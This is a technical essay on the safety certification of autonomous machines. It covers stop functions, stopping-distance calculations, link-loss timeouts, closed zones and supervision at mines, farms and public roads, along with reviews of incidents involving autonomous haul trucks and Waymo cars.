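The categories suit a machine tool better than a haul truck. If a loaded truck loses motor power on a ramp, it will roll unless brakes hold it, and it may also lose its power steering. For machines that can exceed 20 km/h, the steering standard ISO 5010 requires a secondary steering system that takes over automatically when the primary one loses power. Category 1 is often the better choice for a moving truck because it keeps power available until the truck has stopped.

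Clause 4.2 does not assign a category to either of its stop functions, so a machine could be in the halted state with its engine running and its hydraulics under pressure. That would be a serious hazard to anyone who walks up to it.

### Restarting a halted machine

ISO 14118 deals with machines that start unexpectedly. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), automation has blurred the difference between a machine that has stopped and one that is merely at rest, and has made unexpected starts more likely. Many hazardous events have involved machines that someone had stopped to diagnose or correct a fault. Causes of unexpected starts include a control system failure, an ill-timed sensor signal, the return of power after an interruption, and gravity. A normal step in an automatic cycle can also surprise a person.

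In May 2021, two autonomous trucks in Western Australia lost communications and stopped, then drove forward as two operators tried to board them, according to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021).

ISO 14118 requires a warning signal and a delayed start wherever the operator can't see every danger zone from the control station, or where nobody can detect or rule out people in those zones. The delay must be long enough for people to leave or to prevent the start, for instance by pressing an emergency stop. This requirement will often apply when an operator restarts a truck from a distant control room.

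ISO 17757 only recommends that autonomous machines be capable of the same audible warnings as the manned machines on the site, including a warning before they move. A supplier would have a weak case for arguing that this recommendation replaces the stricter rule because ISO 17757 takes precedence over general standards. The recommendation covers the sounds a machine makes and doesn't address how long it must wait before moving.

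The machine needs to be in approach mode before people climb aboard, because a remote operator could end a halted state. Repairs may require full isolation, which ISO 14118 defines as four steps. Workers disconnect the machine from its power supplies, lock the disconnecting device if necessary, release or restrain stored energy such as a raised bucket, and verify that these steps worked. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

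### The delay that the braking test leaves out

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The standard uses "shall" for providing stop functions and for requiring an operator for the restart. It uses "should" for the supplier's documentation of performance criteria for each stop function, including the expected and maximum delay before the braking system activates. Clause 4.2 sets no upper limit on that delay, and a supplier could leave out both figures and still meet the clause.

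The code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum also recommends, but does not require, that suppliers tell mines how quickly the system responds so that the mines can use the figure in their safety plans.

The braking test does not measure the delay before a remote stop command reaches the brakes. On a machine with a driver, timing starts when the driver presses the brake pedal. On an autonomous machine, under clause 4.6.2, it starts when the brake subsystem receives the on-board command. By then the radio network has delivered the stop message and the on-board software has processed it, so a slow network or an overloaded computer does not affect the result.

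This is a sensible way to test brakes because it makes results comparable between machines, and the test for manned machines also leaves out the driver's reaction time. But the result is not the distance in which a person can stop the machine. Clause 10, on communications, may limit some of the delay that the test leaves out, but little more than its headings is public.

ISO also allows a lower test speed if the autonomous system can't reach the usual one. In its example, a system that keeps the truck to 40 km/h on slopes of 8% to 10% can be tested at 40 km/h. The result then holds only while the software enforces that limit. Malm and colleagues similarly say that if speed control is less reliable than the stop function, stopping distance must be calculated from the machine's maximum speed, not its actual speed. Even if a learned controller usually drives a truck at 25 km/h, the calculation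 must therefore use the truck's maximum speed unless something at least as reliable as the stop function prevents it from going faster than 25 km/h.

Clause 4.6 also requires every autonomous system to be able to stop the machine from on board, and to check that the braking and steering systems have reached safe temperatures and pressures before the machine enters autonomous mode. If the system detects a loss of stored braking energy, it must keep the machine in a safe state.

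### How far the machine travels

At a given speed, the stopping distance depends on the total delay *t* between the button press and the brake subsystem receiving the command, and on the average deceleration *a* from then on.

During the delay, a machine moving at speed *v* covers a distance of *v·t*. The brakes then reduce its speed evenly to zero, which takes *v/a* seconds. The average speed while braking is half the initial speed, so the braking distance is (*v*/2)·(*v/a*), or *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

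d = v·t + v²/(2a).

The time the brakes take to build up force belongs in *a*. ISO (1996), an older edition of the brake standard, defines mean deceleration from the instant actuation of the brake control begins, so adding the build-up time to *t* as well would count it twice.

The following table uses assumed values, not measurements of any truck. It uses a deceleration of 2 m/s² on a dry road and 1 m/s² on a wet one. At 50 km/h, a truck travels 13.9 metres every second.

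| Assumed case | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry road, 1.5 s delay | 21 m | 48 m | 69 m |
| 50 km/h, wet road, 1.5 s delay | 21 m | 96 m | 117 m |
| 50 km/h, dry road, 1.5 s delay plus 5 s link timeout | 90 m | 48 m | 138 m |
| 25 km/h, dry road, 1.5 s delay | 10 m | 12 m | 22 m |

A braking test would measure 48 metres in both the first and third cases, even though the truck in the third case travels twice as far before it stops. The five-second timeout adds about 69 metres, as much as the entire stop in the first case.

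Halving the speed reduces the total by about two thirds, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Lower speed is also the remedy when a truck can't see far enough ahead. For a truck that detects obstacles at a range *R*, the formula gives a maximum speed of

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aR).

With a sensor range of 50 metres and a delay of 1.5 seconds, the speed limit is about 41 km/h on the dry road and 31 km/h on the wet one. The delay here covers the sensors and on-board software, because the truck stops itself without a radio command.

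A 10% downhill ramp lengthens a truck's stopping distance about as much as a wet road does. Gravity cancels almost 1 m/s² of braking, so a truck that slows at 2 m/s² on a level dry road slows at only about 1 m/s² on the ramp. If the ramp is also wet, brakes that manage only 1 m/s² on the level will hardly slow the truck at all. A stop button can't help then, so the mine has to slow or suspend the trucks before they reach the ramp. The Western Australian code gives stopping work in bad weather as an example of a primary control.

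Real figures are scarce, and none seems to be public for a commercial autonomous truck's full stop, from button press to standstill. NSW Resources, the mining regulator of New South Wales, has published a worked brake calculation for a dump truck that weighs 100 tonnes loaded and can reach 40 km/h. It uses a net deceleration of 0.75 m/s² for the service brakes. At that rate, the truck would need 82 metres and about 15 seconds to stop from its top speed, not counting any delay before braking starts. The deceleration is a design input, not a measurement, and the equations assume that the tyres don't skid.

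Malm and colleagues give optimistic examples of machines that stop from 10 m/s in one or two seconds, whereas the truck in the New South Wales calculation would need 13 seconds. They are still right that delay matters, since each second of it at 10 m/s adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. The sources of delay they list include sensor uncertainty, computing time, communication on and off the machine, and actuator response.

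Because people also move, Malm and colleagues suggest adding the distance a person walks towards the machine during the delays, at 1.6 m/s, and perhaps an arm's reach of 85 centimetres. In the table's first case, the truck takes 8.4 seconds from button press to standstill, and somebody who has not noticed it could walk 13 metres in that time.

The excavator that swings through a quarter of a circle in a second and a half also keeps turning while it brakes. At an assumed braking rate of 60 degrees per second squared, it turns another 30 degrees, for a total of a third of a circle. The braking tests that clause 4.6.2 cites cover only a machine's travel. A halted state requires all motion to stop, including the swing, so a certifier should separately measure how far the machine swings before it stops.

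To find the full stopping distance, a certifier should have somebody press the actual stop device while the loaded machine is moving at its maximum speed. The machine should be on the steepest permitted slope, in the weakest radio coverage, with as much network traffic as a full fleet would produce. A few such stops show how the whole chain works but reveal little about rare delays. Even 300 trials without a slow stop would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of stops are slow. Engineers can collect far more data on the radio part by logging thousands of test messages during normal work, without braking each time.

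A radio message can always arrive late or not at all, so such testing cannot prove a maximum delay, and only a timer on the machine can enforce one.

### What happens when the link fails

A machine can detect a lost link only when a message it was due to receive doesn't arrive. The control system therefore sends a short message, called a *heartbeat*, at regular intervals. Each valid heartbeat restarts a timer on the machine. If the timer runs out, the machine makes a *link-loss stop* without waiting for a command.

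Similar checks run on the machine's own equipment. In Coal Age (2018), a representative of the mining-technology company Modular described a system that checks for data at least once a second and slows the truck if confirmation signals from its sensors do not arrive. At 50 km/h, the truck travels up to 14 metres between checks.

The link-loss timer also determines how late an all-stop can be. If the network fails just before the operator presses the button, the stop command never arrives and the truck continues until its timer runs out. With a five-second timeout and 1.5 seconds of onboard delay, 6.5 seconds pass before the brakes receive a command. The documentation should give 6.5 seconds as the maximum delay, even if a stop usually takes effect within a second.

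The limit holds only if a failure that blocks stop commands also blocks heartbeats. A software fault could let heartbeats through while stop commands wait in a queue. One way to prevent this is to have each heartbeat permit the truck to keep moving for a short time. The all-stop then works by withholding that permission, so a lost message can only stop the truck sooner.

### How long should the timeout be?

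A short timeout limits how far a truck drives after losing its link, but it also makes the truck stop for harmless gaps in the signal. The number of these false stops can change sharply with the length of the timeout. Suppose the control system sends ten heartbeats a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1% of them are lost, each independently of the others. The probability that *n* particular heartbeats in a row are all lost is then 0.01ⁿ.

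If the truck stops after two missed heartbeats, it will make about 3.6 false stops an hour, which no mine would tolerate. Stopping after three reduces this to about one every 28 hours, but a fleet of 50 would still have nearly two an hour. Waiting for five nearly eliminates false stops, and the timeout is still only half a second.

In practice, though, lost heartbeats are not independent. A truck that passes behind a pit wall may lose every heartbeat for three seconds, and with a half-second timeout it would stop there on every trip. The mine could lengthen the timeout to more than three seconds, but a truck moving at 50 km/h would then travel about 42 metres after losing the signal before it began to stop. The mine could instead install another transmitter, which would cost money but not add to the stopping distance.

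The EU's Machinery Directive requires a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it does not receive correct signals, including when it loses communication. Malm and colleagues explain that the time allowed depends on the risk assessment. The European standard for crane controls, EN 13557, allows 500 milliseconds to initiate the stop, which they consider a good estimate for autonomous mobile machines when there is no better information. At 50 km/h, that delay adds 7 metres to the stopping distance.

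The crane limit may be too strict for some trucks. A crane under radio control depends on its operator for every movement, but an autonomous truck may be able to follow its route and detect obstacles on its own for a while. Malm and colleagues accept this and make the permissible gap depend on how well the machine navigates and detects objects, whether it can recognise forbidden areas, and whether the area is empty or contains traffic or people. But once the gap exceeds the limit from the risk assessment, the machine must stop even if its own sensors work perfectly.

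They are right to insist on this, because a truck that has lost its link may not receive word that another truck has right of way at the next junction or that a mine worker has just entered the zone. Its operator can also no longer stop it. The Western Australian code has a similar aim, though not necessarily the same method. Under the code, an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a conventional one even when it loses communications.

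False stops cause problems too. Cisco, which sells network equipment to mines, warns that a broken link shuts the vehicle down and can set off further stoppages. The company has an interest in stressing the problem, but the mechanism is plausible, since a truck that stops on a single-lane ramp blocks every truck behind it. Malm and colleagues add that frequent hard stops can wear out the machine. False stops can also endanger people, because someone may have to enter the zone to recover the truck, as the two operators in Western Australia did.

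Responding in stages is a better compromise than a single timeout. After a short gap in the signal the truck slows down, and after a longer one it stops. In the table's example, slowing from 50 to 25 km/h reduces the remaining stopping distance from 69 metres to 22. If the signal returns, the truck speeds up again and nobody has to go out to it. This works only if the truck can drive safely by itself during the gap. A semi-autonomous machine that is under remote control when the signal is lost should stop at once.

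### Messages that arrive wrong

A link can also deliver wrong messages. Malm and colleagues describe seven kinds of error: a message may be repeated, lost, inserted from another source, out of order, corrupted, late, or disguised as a different kind of message. If the operator sends "start" and then "stop" but the two arrive in reverse order, the machine will be moving when the operator believes it has halted.

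Engineers usually assume that the radio network may be unreliable, so safety software at each end adds its own checks. They call this approach the *black channel*. The software uses sequence numbers to detect missing or out-of-order messages, time stamps to detect old ones, and sender identities to guard against messages from the wrong source. It also uses a checksum, a number calculated from the message's content, which usually makes it possible to detect changes caused by interference. Every safety-related link also needs a set time window, and the machine stops if the receiver gets no acceptable message within it.

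This approach lets a mine use an ordinary commercial network for safety messages, because most network failures then stop the machine rather than cause a dangerous movement. There is still a small chance that a wrong message passes every check. Designers usually allow the link no more than 1% of the dangerous failures permitted for the whole safety function. For performance level d, that 1% is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

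Malm and colleagues consider performance level d appropriate for stopping a machine when it detects a person. The same level then applies to detecting the person, generating the stop command and controlling the brakes, because a chain can't achieve a higher level than its weakest part. The mechanical brakes fall under the brake standard. Malm and colleagues also reproduce a list of thirteen communication problems from ISO 17757. The first is a safety-critical signal that never arrives, so that nobody can stop the machine remotely. Others include inaccurate tracking of people and insufficient control of junctions. The standard does not assign performance levels to the messages, so suppliers and mines have to work these out through the risk assessment.

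A certifier also has to find out who can change the timeout after approval. *System and Method for Autonomous Vehicle Communications Protocols*, a patent text, describes a vehicle that measures the delay between its controller and its other on-board systems and stops if the delay exceeds a limit the user can set. An adjustable limit is useful because sites differ, but mine staff tired of false stops could raise it from half a second to five seconds, adding more than 60 metres to the distance a truck travels after losing its link. The Western Australian code recommends controls against unauthorised changes to settings and a record of every change. A certificate for the stop function should state the longest timeout it covers, and any increase beyond that should require a new assessment.

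## What do supervision and closed zones contribute, and what happens without them?

A truck travelling at 50 km/h may need about 70 metres to stop after somebody presses the stop button, and it travels further while that person is still noticing the danger. Mines therefore treat the button as a backup. Their main protection is to keep people away from the trucks, using a closed zone, rules on who may enter it and a supervisor who watches the fleet from a control room. Farms, building sites and public roads have weaker versions of these safeguards or none at all, so the machine itself has to provide the missing protection.

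### How a mine keeps people and trucks apart

The text of the zone access clause in ISO 17757 is not public, but the contents list of a draft from BSI, the British standards body, shows that the clause also covers permissions and security. The code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum gives more detail. It advises mines to separate driverless trucks from manned vehicles where possible, control the entry points and protect the perimeter. It also recommends considering where to put fuel bays, workshops and meal rooms, since each one inside the zone gives people a reason to enter. Manned light vehicles may get separate roads.

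Suppose a driverless truck stops at the side of a haul road with a faulty sensor, and a mechanic has to look at it. The details differ between mines, but the code's recommendations and the functions in ISO 17757 suggest roughly this sequence.

The supervisor first considers whether anyone needs to enter the zone. The code suggests restricted operating modes after some minor faults, so the truck may be able to drive slowly to a service bay outside the zone. If it can't, the mechanic drives to the boundary, where earth banks and signs deter people who have taken a wrong turn. The mechanic needs permission from the control room and the right training to go through the gate. Under the code, everyone on site should learn about the hazards of driverless machines, and workers need a documented competence assessment before they start. They should also know how to recognise a machine that is not operating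 as intended.

Before the mechanic goes in, the supervisor closes that stretch of road in the software so the task planner stops sending trucks along it. The mechanic's vehicle carries a tracking unit that reports its position, or follows an escort vehicle that has one. If a truck comes down the road anyway, its sensors should detect the vehicle and trigger the brakes. If that fails, the mechanic can press the remote stop, provided he or she notices the truck in time.

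A light shows whether the broken-down truck is in autonomous mode. The mechanic waits for approach mode and isolates the power before starting the repair. The supervisor reopens the road only when everyone is out. According to the code, the state's mining law requires a report when a machine starts without the "all clear" or fails to stop on command, but not when a truck fails to start on command.

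### How independent are the layers?

The code suggests *layers of protection analysis* as one way to identify risks. In this method, engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails. If the gate procedure, the road closure and the truck's sensors each fail one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million.

That multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently, and some of those protecting the mechanic do not. The road closure, the tracking unit and the remote stop may all use the same radio network. The same supervisor lets the mechanic in and closes the road, so a supervisor who confuses two broken-down trucks could send the mechanic to one and close the road around the other. If a mistake made once in 100 times defeats both the gate procedure and the road closure, the combined failure rate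 rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

The truck's own sensors work without the radio or the supervisor, so they are the most valuable safeguard when something else has gone wrong. In a machine with a learned controller, their failures may also be the hardest for engineers to predict. A certifier should therefore ask what each safeguard depends on, as well as how many there are.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

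The supervisor lets people into the closed zone, closes roads, helps when a truck cannot continue by itself and, if necessary, presses the all-stop. There is little public guidance on this job. The Western Australian code does not apply to remote operations centres, although some companies run their trucks from a city far from the mine. Its chapter on supervision covers team leaders, who check training and equipment, rather than people watching a screen.

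No mining company seems to have published how many trucks one person watches, or how many alarms that person receives in a shift. Research on drones and cars offers some guidance. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets, describes a measure called *fan-out*, which estimates the largest number of machines one person can control. In its simplest form it is

fan-out = activity time / interaction time,

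where activity time is how long a machine works before it needs attention again, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it each time. If a truck needs help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, the fan-out is 30.

Thirty such trucks would take up all of a supervisor's time, and even 20 would create queues. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing calculation shows that with 20 trucks the supervisor would already be busy when nearly 60% of requests arrived, and the average wait would be about two and a half minutes. That delay hardly matters if a parked truck needs a new route, but it matters a great deal if somebody has walked into the zone. Urgent alarms therefore have to be handled first, which requires the software to classify them correctly.

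Fan-out also doesn't measure how well the supervisor understands what is happening. *FleetScape* describes three levels of situational awareness: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. A supervisor might see that truck 14 has slowed, realise that it has detected something, and foresee that the truck behind it will soon have to brake. As a fleet grows, the supervisor has to switch between individual machines and the overall job, which is harder when the information is spread over separate maps, camera feeds and status panels.

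Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how people cope with several vehicles at once. Their 23 participants guided simulated driverless cars through road works. Requests for help came from one to four cars at a time, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Each person handled 30 requests. Participants used three methods: drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the car to follow, and choosing among paths that the system proposed.

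The participants could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse. They preferred choosing among proposed paths and resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw paths themselves. The extra work of drawing may partly explain this. At the standard zoom, drawing took at least ten inputs per car, compared with three for proposed paths. Drawing paths for four cars therefore required at least 40 inputs in two minutes, or one every three seconds, although participants could reduce this by zooming out.

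Pilot tests had already shown that four requests at once were highly demanding. All the cars in the experiment needed help at the same moment, so the result doesn't mean a mine supervisor can watch only four trucks. The participants also had no background in the industry, and the simulation left out network delays. The study measured how people answer requests, so it can't show whether they would notice a danger that no vehicle had reported.

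Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and had to assist in five events. The participants wanted more information, including an all-round view of each truck's surroundings, and were unsure when a truck could take over again.

### When every machine needs help at once

The queueing calculation assumes that trucks run into trouble independently, but one cause can stop a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually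 contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. The cars later completed their trips, and Waymo updated the software.

A mine could face a smaller version of this if a radio mast failed and every truck made a link-loss stop. Each restart needs an operator, so one supervisor taking two minutes per truck would need 40 minutes to restart 20 trucks. The pressure to hurry would be greatest while people were walking around the zone to find out what had happened. The Western Australian code lists remote restarts by someone without proper situational awareness among the risks that mines should consider.

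A mine that sets its staffing by the average number of requests will be short of people when many requests arrive at once. It could call in more supervisors or limit how many trucks they may restart at a time. The limit reduces production but needs no extra staff.

### Supervising is different from intervening in time

A supervisor who notices a problem may still act too late. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on how drivers take back control from automated cars, reports an analysis of 520 takeovers. The average takeover time ranged across studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

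At 50 km/h, a truck travels 38 metres in the average case of 2.72 seconds and 275 metres in the slowest case of 19.79 seconds. The stop chain begins only after that. Adding the 69 metres from the earlier dry-road example gives total stopping distances of 107 metres and 344 metres.

These times come from drivers who were in the car. A remote supervisor has to work out which truck is in trouble and what is around it, and will often take longer. But pressing an all-stop is simpler than steering out of danger, so the times are only a rough guide. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work by Cummings and others, who consider it unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds. That limits remote takeover to vehicles that are travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h) or have already pulled over.

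Supervisors are more useful for decisions that take minutes. They can close a road before blasting, slow the fleet as rain sets in or refuse to let a visitor enter. They can't be expected to save somebody who steps out 60 metres in front of a truck. A certifier should count the supervisor as a safeguard only against hazards that develop more slowly than supervisors respond. A test of that response time should use real staff, the normal number of machines and several alarms at once.

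### Building sites and farms

Building sites also have fences, but mainly to keep the public out. Inside the fence, surveyors, pipe layers and delivery drivers work close to the machines, and a labourer may stand beside a trench while an excavator digs it. The dangerous area moves as the work progresses, so a map of it may be wrong within days. Many workers work for subcontractors and may be on site for only a day, which makes training harder than at a mine.

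A large road project can still create a closed zone within the site, for instance by giving autonomous dump trucks their own haul road. A contractor can also keep people and machines apart by running the machines at night. Neither works for a trench in a busy street, where the excavator and the worker laying pipe need to be in the same place at the same time. There, a person has to take control whenever somebody comes near, or the machine has to detect people reliably and stop before it reaches them.

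Farm machines have their own standard, ISO 18497, which ISO reissued in four parts in 2024. The part on operating zones, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers systems that prevent a machine from unintentionally leaving its zone, but not the zone itself. The boundary may be virtual or physical, and a physical boundary may be natural or man-made.

Under the standard, the manufacturer has to design the tractor so that it stays in the field, but nobody has to keep people out, which a fence would also do. The standard gives guidance on what manufacturers should tell users about safe working practices and remaining risks. Another part of the series covers obstacle protection systems, which matter more when people can walk in unnoticed.

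The ISO series sets out general principles, which later standards for particular machines are supposed to turn into detailed requirements. ISO chose not to base the series on the six SAE levels of driving automation because farm machines and their functions vary too much for anyone to derive accurate safety requirements from a function's type and mode alone. The series also excludes public roads, although many farmers have to use them to move a tractor between fields.

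Grain Producers Australia's *Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) is a farming code of practice that draws openly on Western Australia's mining code and repeats its advice to separate autonomous machines from manned operations where possible. It assigns duties to manufacturers, importers, distributors and owners. The owner should assess the risks on the farm, write safe work procedures, train the workers, check any computers and radios the farm supplies, and investigate incidents.

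Whole departments share these jobs at a mine, while one person on a family farm may do all of them and drive another tractor at the same time. The written duties look much the same, but a farmer working in the next field cannot supervise the way a control room does.

### Driverless cars and the construction closure

Driverless cars show what can happen when a machine's operating area can't be closed off. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them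 on all California freeways. Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. The company paused freeway driving in its other markets but kept its cars running on California's city streets.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 11 November. Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May, and the company then faced restrictions and took corrective action. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to keep them out of construction zones, according to a TechCrunch report that KQED links to. The fixes evidently did not work in every case.

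The news reports don't explain why the cars entered the closure in November. The cars may have failed to detect the barriers, misinterpreted them or lacked up-to-date information about the road. Whatever the cause, a mine supervisor would have closed the road in the software before the crew arrived. On a freeway, the crew puts out cones and signs, and each car has to recognize them as a boundary. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a weakness shared across the fleet, because cars with the same software, unlike human drivers, may all make the same mistake.

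The DMV responded much as a mine operator would, by shrinking the area where the cars may operate. In April 2026, it gained the power to impose such targeted restrictions. Before that, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's paper.

### What can emergency officials order?

California has also created a temporary version of the closed zone. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can send companies an electronic geofencing directive, which sets a boundary on a digital map. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave the area, and no more cars may enter.

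The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* likewise defines an "avoidance area" as one the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.7 kilometres in two minutes. The directive can keep cars away from a fire that burns for hours, but it can't protect firefighters who have just pulled a hose across the road, so the cars have to recognise that scene themselves.

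Since July 2026, companies have also needed an emergency telephone line whose staff answer within 30 seconds and know the car's situation. Under the Western Australian code, a member of the mine's autonomous mining team should brief the emergency crew and, if necessary, escort them to the location. The telephone line substitutes for that escort, and the 53-minute wait during the power cut shows why it needs enough staff.

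California distinguishes two kinds of remote worker. A *remote driver* does some or all of the driving in real time. A *remote assistant*, whose role is close to a mine supervisor's, may advise the car or give it a new goal but does not drive it. Remote assistants must be able to immobilise the car. The Assembly's paper mentions no limit on how many cars one assistant may handle, although the state limits the working hours of people who drive heavy trucks remotely.

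### What passes from the site to the machine

| Duty | Closed mine | Farm or building site | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping people out of the way | Gates, permits and training | Farmer or site manager, in part | The car has to avoid them |
| Keeping the machine in its area | Earth banks and on-board map | On-board boundary system | On-board limits on autonomous mode |
| Marking a temporary closure | Supervisor changes the map | Whoever is in charge that day | The car has to interpret cones, signs and police |
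| Making people easy to detect | Bright clothing and tracking units | Bright clothing on most sites | Nobody |
| Explaining the machine's signals | Training and mode lights | Short briefing | Nobody |

Without supervision and closed zones, the machine's perception has to replace much of what they contribute. Suppose a site allows a machine to overlook a person in its path at most once in a million hours. In a closed zone, where someone enters a truck's path perhaps once in 1,000 hours, the sensors may miss one person in 1,000. On an open site, where this happens every hour, they may miss only one in a million. To demonstrate these rates with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss for the closed zone and three million for the open site.

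Outside closed zones, machines also meet a wider variety of people and situations. Mine workers are adults in bright clothing who know what a haul truck does, while a car may meet a child behind a parked van or a police officer whose hand signal overrules a green light. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres). Besides detecting a person ahead, the car needed to establish where that person was before it moved off. If it had been in ISO 17757's halted state, an operator would have had a chance to check first.

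The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules place the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must certify that it has designed its cars to be incapable of autonomous driving outside their operational design domain. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that covers faults, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence safety and the safety of the intended function.

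### Can a geofence and good sensors replace the fence?

Supporters of open operation have a reasonable case. Fences fail when people leave gates open or ignore signs. A geofence can move with the work, and software can record every time a machine approaches it. ISO 18497 already accepts virtual boundaries for farm machines. Driverless cars are evidence that on-board detection can work among the public. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, by Waymo's own analysis.

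A geofence can probably keep the machine in, but unlike a physical fence, it doesn't keep people out. It needs a safety margin, because a machine that starts braking at the line will stop beyond it. With the 1.5-second delay and dry-road braking assumed earlier, a machine overshoots by 22 metres at 25 km/h, but by less than 3 metres at 5 km/h. Any positioning error adds to that. The geofence should also have its own position receiver and act directly on the brakes. If it relies on the controller's position estimate, one error could make both the controller and the geofence fail.

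A geofence does not keep people out, so their safety depends on detection. The Waymo figure is strong evidence that detection can make ordinary driving safer. But it is an average over all kinds of trips, and a fleet with a very good average can still drive into construction closures.

The result also doesn't transfer directly to heavy machines. California requires companies to report certain braking events in testing above 5 m/s², so its rules assume that cars can brake that hard. At that rate a car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, while a truck braking at 2 m/s² needs 48. An excavator can also injure someone without driving. No maker of earthmoving machines seems to have published a comparable record from sites where people walk around freely.

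On-board detection can replace a fence if the machine moves slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects people. This may already be realistic for a small roller at walking pace. A fast, heavy truck needs a closed zone until someone has shown that the particular truck can stop in time in the conditions where it will work. A certificate for an autonomous machine should therefore state whether it assumes controlled access, and it should lapse if the site stops controlling access.

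## What do accidents and near misses at autonomous mines show?

Autonomous mines still have accidents, despite their closed zones, supervisors and stop functions. Australian regulators have published the most detailed accounts. In most of these accounts, the machine operated as programmed, but someone nearby did not know what it was programmed to do.

### A junction that existed only in the software

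On 16 August 2014, a driverless truck collided with a manned water cart during the night shift at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia. According to WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, a control room operator had sent the truck round a turning loop to position it under an excavator's bucket. To enter the loop, the truck had to turn right at a junction that was in the control system but had no markings or signs on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way, and its driver recognised the truck's path too late to avoid a collision. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

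Two safeguards worked, but not well enough. The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The water cart's driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The earlier mistake was releasing the loop for use without telling the people who drove there. WorkSafe WA listed poor change management for planning and assigning roads as a contributory cause.

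Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) report in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* that Western Australian mines later gained software that predicts where a manned vehicle is heading, so that a truck can slow down sooner. The screens in manned vehicles help drivers but can still distract or mislead them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, describe a driver who was so focused on the screen between the front seats that the vehicle came to rest about four metres from a truck. In June 2019, another water cart driver misread a truck's position on the display and stopped three metres away.

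### Stopped trucks that were not halted

The near miss in which two trucks drove off as operators tried to board them happened on 29 December 2019, although the regulator did not publish its report until May 2021. DMIRS's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021) also corrects the first account of the cause. (DMIRS was the state's mining regulator at the time.)

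Two autonomous trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Staff believed the trucks had lost their link and could not resume on their own. Two operators went out to recover them manually while others deactivated vehicles in the area.

The trucks had in fact kept their link, but other vehicles nearby had lost theirs. The control system was holding the trucks outside a *safety bubble*, a virtual exclusion area around those vehicles. When somebody deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their last command. They sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

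The horn was the only safeguard that worked. The operators did not look at the trucks' mode lights, and the trucks did not detect anyone about to board. DMIRS suspected that earlier communication problems had made the operators less alert to the danger. It told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also told them to assess the risks of letting staff override safety controls and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control.

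These trucks were waiting, as they would in a queue. They had not made a link-loss stop or a stop that led to the halted state. From the outside, a waiting truck can look the same as one that has lost its link or one that cannot move until an operator acts.

Even the rule that an operator must act before a halted machine can move does not fully cover this case, because someone at the mine did act, but on a different vehicle. A certifier should require someone to confirm that nobody is near the halted machine and then deliberately restart that specific machine.

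A collision in Queensland in August 2023 followed a loss of communications. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground during the outage and left the cab. As the operator was returning, communications resumed and a truck that had been waiting to load began reversing towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom away in time, and the truck damaged the cylinder that moves the excavator's arm. No one was injured.

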